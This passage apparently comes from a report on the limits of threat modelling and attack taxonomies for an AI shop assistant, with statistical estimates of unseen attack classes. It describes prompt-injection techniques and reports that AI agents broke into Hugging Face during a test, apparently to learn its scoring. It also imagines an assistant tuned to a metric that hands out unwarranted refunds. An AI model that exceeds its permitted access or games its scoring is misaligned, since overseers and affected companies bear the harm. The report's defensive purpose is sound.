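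If nobody has listed a property, the tests may never vary it. Suppose the shop's team runs its six covering cases only in short conversations. If the assistant followed its standing instructions less reliably after forty messages, all six tests might still pass, and the table would still show every pair of listed properties as covered. The team could add conversation length as a tenth property, which would double the number of configurations to 1,024, but it would still have no way to rule out an eleventh property that affects the assistant's behavior.

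Chang and colleagues require each dimension to affect which defences work. This keeps the list short but ties it to known defences. For instance, whether a system trusts a source does not affect which defences work until someone builds one that treats trusted sources differently. A careful author could therefore leave out a distinction that a new defence makes important a year later.

### The evidence that six mechanisms are enough

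Damianakis and Psounis make the most systematic attempt to test a list of injection techniques for gaps. They collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, published between 2022 and September 2026, and compared them with their own six mechanisms for influencing a model. They matched 779 categories (52%) to at least one mechanism. The other 709 covered things their taxonomy deliberately excludes, such as how the text arrives or what the attacker wants, and none of the 1,488 required a seventh mechanism.

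This is good evidence that the six mechanisms cover published techniques, but it is little evidence about unpublished ones, because the comparison used only categories that someone had already described. The 1,488 categories also amount to fewer than 1,488 independent checks, since people who write taxonomies read each other's work and often describe the same attacks.

The comparison also shows that many experts can miss the same class of attack. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in the paper's main table have a category for structural spoofing, even though most of the attacks sampled from the LLMail-Inject competition used it.

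The labelling rules can also hide a new class of attack. Instruction manipulation, one of the six mechanisms, includes any plain command, and annotators choose it when nothing else fits. Nearly all the templates from published test sets carry this label. An injection that worked in a new way would therefore still get a label, and someone would have to notice that the label didn't explain why the attack succeeded.

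Damianakis and Psounis add a class only if it meets four conditions:

- It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
- Nobody can describe it as a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
- A defence targets it that differs from the defences for existing classes.

Requiring three sources makes sense for a shared vocabulary, because otherwise every odd one-off report would become a class. But it also means that a class enters the list only after people have reported it, so if the shop were the first victim of a new class of attack, the taxonomy would not yet include it. Read literally, the condition about defences could delay entry further, since an attack that nobody knew how to stop would not qualify. The shop's team is preparing for attacks rather than standardising terms,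 so one plausible hypothesis should be enough to add a class to its own list.

Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes "a heuristic approximation" and treat the classes' coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. The classes rest on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. They would add a class if attackers found a seventh part of the text that changes whether a model complies, and merge two if models turned out to process them in the same way. Their taxonomy excludes altered images and sounds that contain no readable instruction, and they acknowledge that the decisive trick in many real incidents was how the text arrived. Even if the six classes were complete, the shop would need other lists, because the double refund involves no injection.

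### Features that do not exist yet

A team can examine only the system it has or plans. An assistant without memory can't save an attacker's rule for later, so its threat model need not cover that attack. Shostack acknowledges that the design and deployment patterns of 2026 deeply influenced PHANTOM-B. Damianakis and Psounis note that HackAPrompt, a list of 29 techniques from 2023, predates agents.

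People can sometimes anticipate attacks on a future feature, as Greshake and colleagues did with memory in 2023, but only if they guess the feature correctly.

Suppose the shop later allows customers' own agents to negotiate refunds with its assistant. An agent could then make hundreds of slightly different requests an hour and record which arguments led to the largest refund. Nothing in today's diagram would lead the team to consider this attack. The team knows when to look again from the events that reopen the threat model, but it still has to work out what could go wrong.

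### Attackers who choose what defenders left out

A nearly complete list gives nearly complete protection against accidents, but not against attacks. If the faults on a list cause 95% of a product's failures, repairing them prevents 95% of the failures. But if the shop blocks 19 of 20 ways to obtain a false refund, a fraudster who finds the twentieth can use it every time.

Published lists can help attackers by showing what defenders have probably prepared for. The attackers in LLMail-Inject, for instance, favoured obfuscation, which published test sets barely cover. Finding a gap still takes effort, and some attackers will give up or choose another target. But a team can't estimate the share of attacks it will stop from the share of classes it has covered.

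### Harm without an outside attacker

Lists built around attackers also omit harm that no outsider intends. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

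For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion from outside, which an ordinary threat model covers, but for OpenAI the harm came from its own agents. PIAtlas and the nine dimensions both start with text that an attacker has written, so neither has a category for such an event. Some broader lists do, such as PHANTOM-B, which includes over-reliance and hallucination, and OWASP's list for agents, which includes "rogue agents".

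The shop could face a milder version. Suppose it rates its assistant by how quickly it closes complaints, and a developer adjusts the system to improve that score. The new version might pay €40 to anyone who complains, because a refund ends most conversations. The shop would then lose money without anyone attacking it. The team can find this threat by asking what losses each action could cause, without first asking who would want to cause them.

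### What a team can estimate

A team can't count the attack classes it has never seen, but it can get some indication of how many there are from the classes it has seen only once or twice. Suppose the team has sorted 200 findings from tests and reviews, each into one class. Eight classes contain one finding each, four contain two each, and the other 184 findings belong to classes with three or more.

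The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next finding belongs to a new class. With *n* findings and f₁ classes seen exactly once, it is

f₁ / n = 8 / 200 = 4%

If we hide one of the 200 findings at random, its class will be absent from the other 199 only if the team saw that class once. The chance of picking such a finding is 8 in 200. The next finding has roughly the same chance of belonging to a class the team has not yet seen.

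The Chao1 estimator gives a minimum for the number of unseen classes. If f₂ classes turned up exactly twice, it is approximately

f₁² / (2f₂) = 8² / (2 × 4) = 8

If a team has seen many attack classes once and few twice, it has probably only begun to find the rare ones. An estimate of the total number of classes from these counts is a minimum, because much rarer classes don't appear in them.

Both results depend on how the team defines a class. The chance of a new class would be 100% if the team counted every rewording as a separate class, since all 200 findings would be unique, and zero if it put everything under "misuse of the assistant". Defining classes by the controls that can stop them at least gives the number a practical meaning. Chao1 is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If two of the four classes seen twice had been found a third time, f₂ would be 2 and the estimate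 would rise from 8 unseen classes to 16.

### From counting species to testing software

Ecologists use these estimators because they can't catch every insect in a forest. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs to look for faults. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and what the software does with that input corresponds to the insect's species.

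In his main example, a fuzzer tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. A "species" was a path that an input takes through the code, together with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer found no crash in a week, so the estimate also served as an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

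The estimated number of paths was less stable. Böhme's figures imply a total of about 6,370 after 12 hours, 5,200 after a day and 5,408 after a week, when the fuzzer had found 5,392. The first estimate was too high and the second too low. One likely reason is that this fuzzer uses earlier results to choose later inputs, whereas the estimators assume that each input is an independent draw. Böhme nevertheless found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision across six programs.

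Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, also gives a formula for what further testing would achieve. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen classes, *m* more findings should reveal about

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

new ones. For the shop, 200 more findings would reveal about five of the eight estimated classes and reduce the chance of a new one from 4% to about 1.5%. The team could use this to decide whether doubling its work was worthwhile.

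Researchers are still investigating how reliable such estimates are. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that the assumptions behind them may be unreasonable for real programs. They propose generating artificial programs with a known number of reachable parts and comparing the estimates with that number. They also plan to group the same test data into longer or shorter periods, which should not change a reliable estimate.

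*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. Developers often check their results repeatedly and stop once the risk looks low, which makes an ordinary statistical limit unreliable. The paper's method gives an upper limit on the risk that stays valid however often the developer checks. It also lets a developer count a failure as new if existing fixes would not address it, which is close to what this report means by an attack class. On records of real coding sessions, the method produced tighter limits than a simple Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks.

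### Which assumptions fail

All these methods extrapolate from a sample, so they work only if future cases resemble that sample. Attackers and changing software break that condition in several ways.

| Assumption | Where it is reasonable | How it fails for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Findings are independent draws from the same source | A fuzzer that generates inputs at random | Attackers learn from failures and copy published attacks |
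| The set of classes stays the same | Tests of one version of a program | A new tool or data source creates new classes |
| Testers recognise every failure they cause | Crashes | A false sentence in an answer looks like any other sentence |
| The tests can produce every relevant input | A program that reads one type of file | Tests that use only text never include a photograph |

Böhme acknowledges most of these limits. He gives the example of a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low, which a fuzzer will miss if it can't simulate that condition. He also restricts the estimate of remaining risk to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. The shop's 4% likewise applies only to people who search as its own team did. A dishonest courier driver, who knows things about deliveries that the team doesn't, may find a new class on the first try.

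Li and colleagues assume that the system will face a fixed mix of tasks after release. They extend the method to tests drawn from a different mix, but an attacker can change the mix after seeing how the system responds. Their limit is therefore more useful for failures in everyday use than for attacks.

A new feature causes an error that is harder to notice. If the shop lets its assistant read photographs, the calculation still gives 4%, even though the 200 old findings contain no information about photographs. The team should start a new count for the changed part.

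The estimates are therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If one finding in four still belongs to a class seen only once, the list is clearly unfinished. But a team with no such findings may have found every class, or only those its search methods can reveal.

### What vulnerability forecasts predict

Forecasters can estimate how many vulnerabilities will be added to the public CVE register each year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, gave a median forecast of about 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673.

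FIRST's forecast for 2025 was fairly accurate, with an error of 7.48%. But Computer Weekly reports that the count passed the top of the predicted range on the last day of the year, ending at 49,972, and that FIRST reviewed its method as a result.

In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) found that publications from January to April were 46.3% above the 2026 forecast, and he raised the expected total for the year to 65,632. Gamblin, who co-wrote the forecast, gives the original figure as 43,757, not 59,427. The new total is 50% above the lower figure but only about 10% above the higher one. It is well within the 90% interval, but the top of that interval is almost four times the bottom.

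APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the increase in CVEs to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, told SecurityBrief that people had become better at finding flaws, not that software had become less secure. FIRST's forecast therefore predicts how many flaws people will find and register, which depends partly on how hard they look.

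In its press release, DRJ's *first releases 2026 vulnerability report projecting record breaking common vulnerabilities and exposures*, FIRST also promises updates on "what kinds" of vulnerabilities to expect, based on CVSS, a standard system for rating severity. CVSS records features such as whether an attacker can reach a flaw over a network and what privileges the attack requires. Such a forecast could help a company plan its repairs, but it sorts future flaws by values already defined in CVSS. No one could have learned from a perfect forecast of the 2022 total that prompt injection was about to become a new class of attack.

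### Whether an incomplete list is worth the cost

A threat model can be worth making without being complete. For the shop, two ninety-minute meetings of five people take 15 person-hours, which would cost €900 at €60 an hour. The team estimated that split refunds alone could cost between €750 and €15,000 a year. Finding that one flaw would probably pay for the meetings and the repair within a year or two, however many other attacks the team missed.

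The reply is weaker where an attacker can easily switch methods. If the shop scans e-mail bodies but not attachments, an attacker can move to an attachment with almost no effort, so the scanner may prevent very little loss. A limit in the payment function covers both routes. The benefit of predicting an attack therefore depends on the control the team chooses in response.

Preparing for too narrow a set of attacks can do harm. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which developers trained a model to resist additional attacks, mostly variations on two templates. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also cites research on jailbreaks in which training on a wider range of skills improved resistance to unseen attacks with the same amount of training data. These results concern model training, and the first comes from a single experiment, but they suggest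 that an incomplete list can help against attacks that aren't on it, provided it is varied.

The reply also assumes that having a threat model won't lead the shop to take more risks. Suppose the exercise saves €5,000 a year, and the owner is so reassured that she allows refunds of up to €1,000 without approval, where the limit used to be €100. An attack the team missed could then cost ten times as much per refund, and six such refunds would cancel the year's savings.
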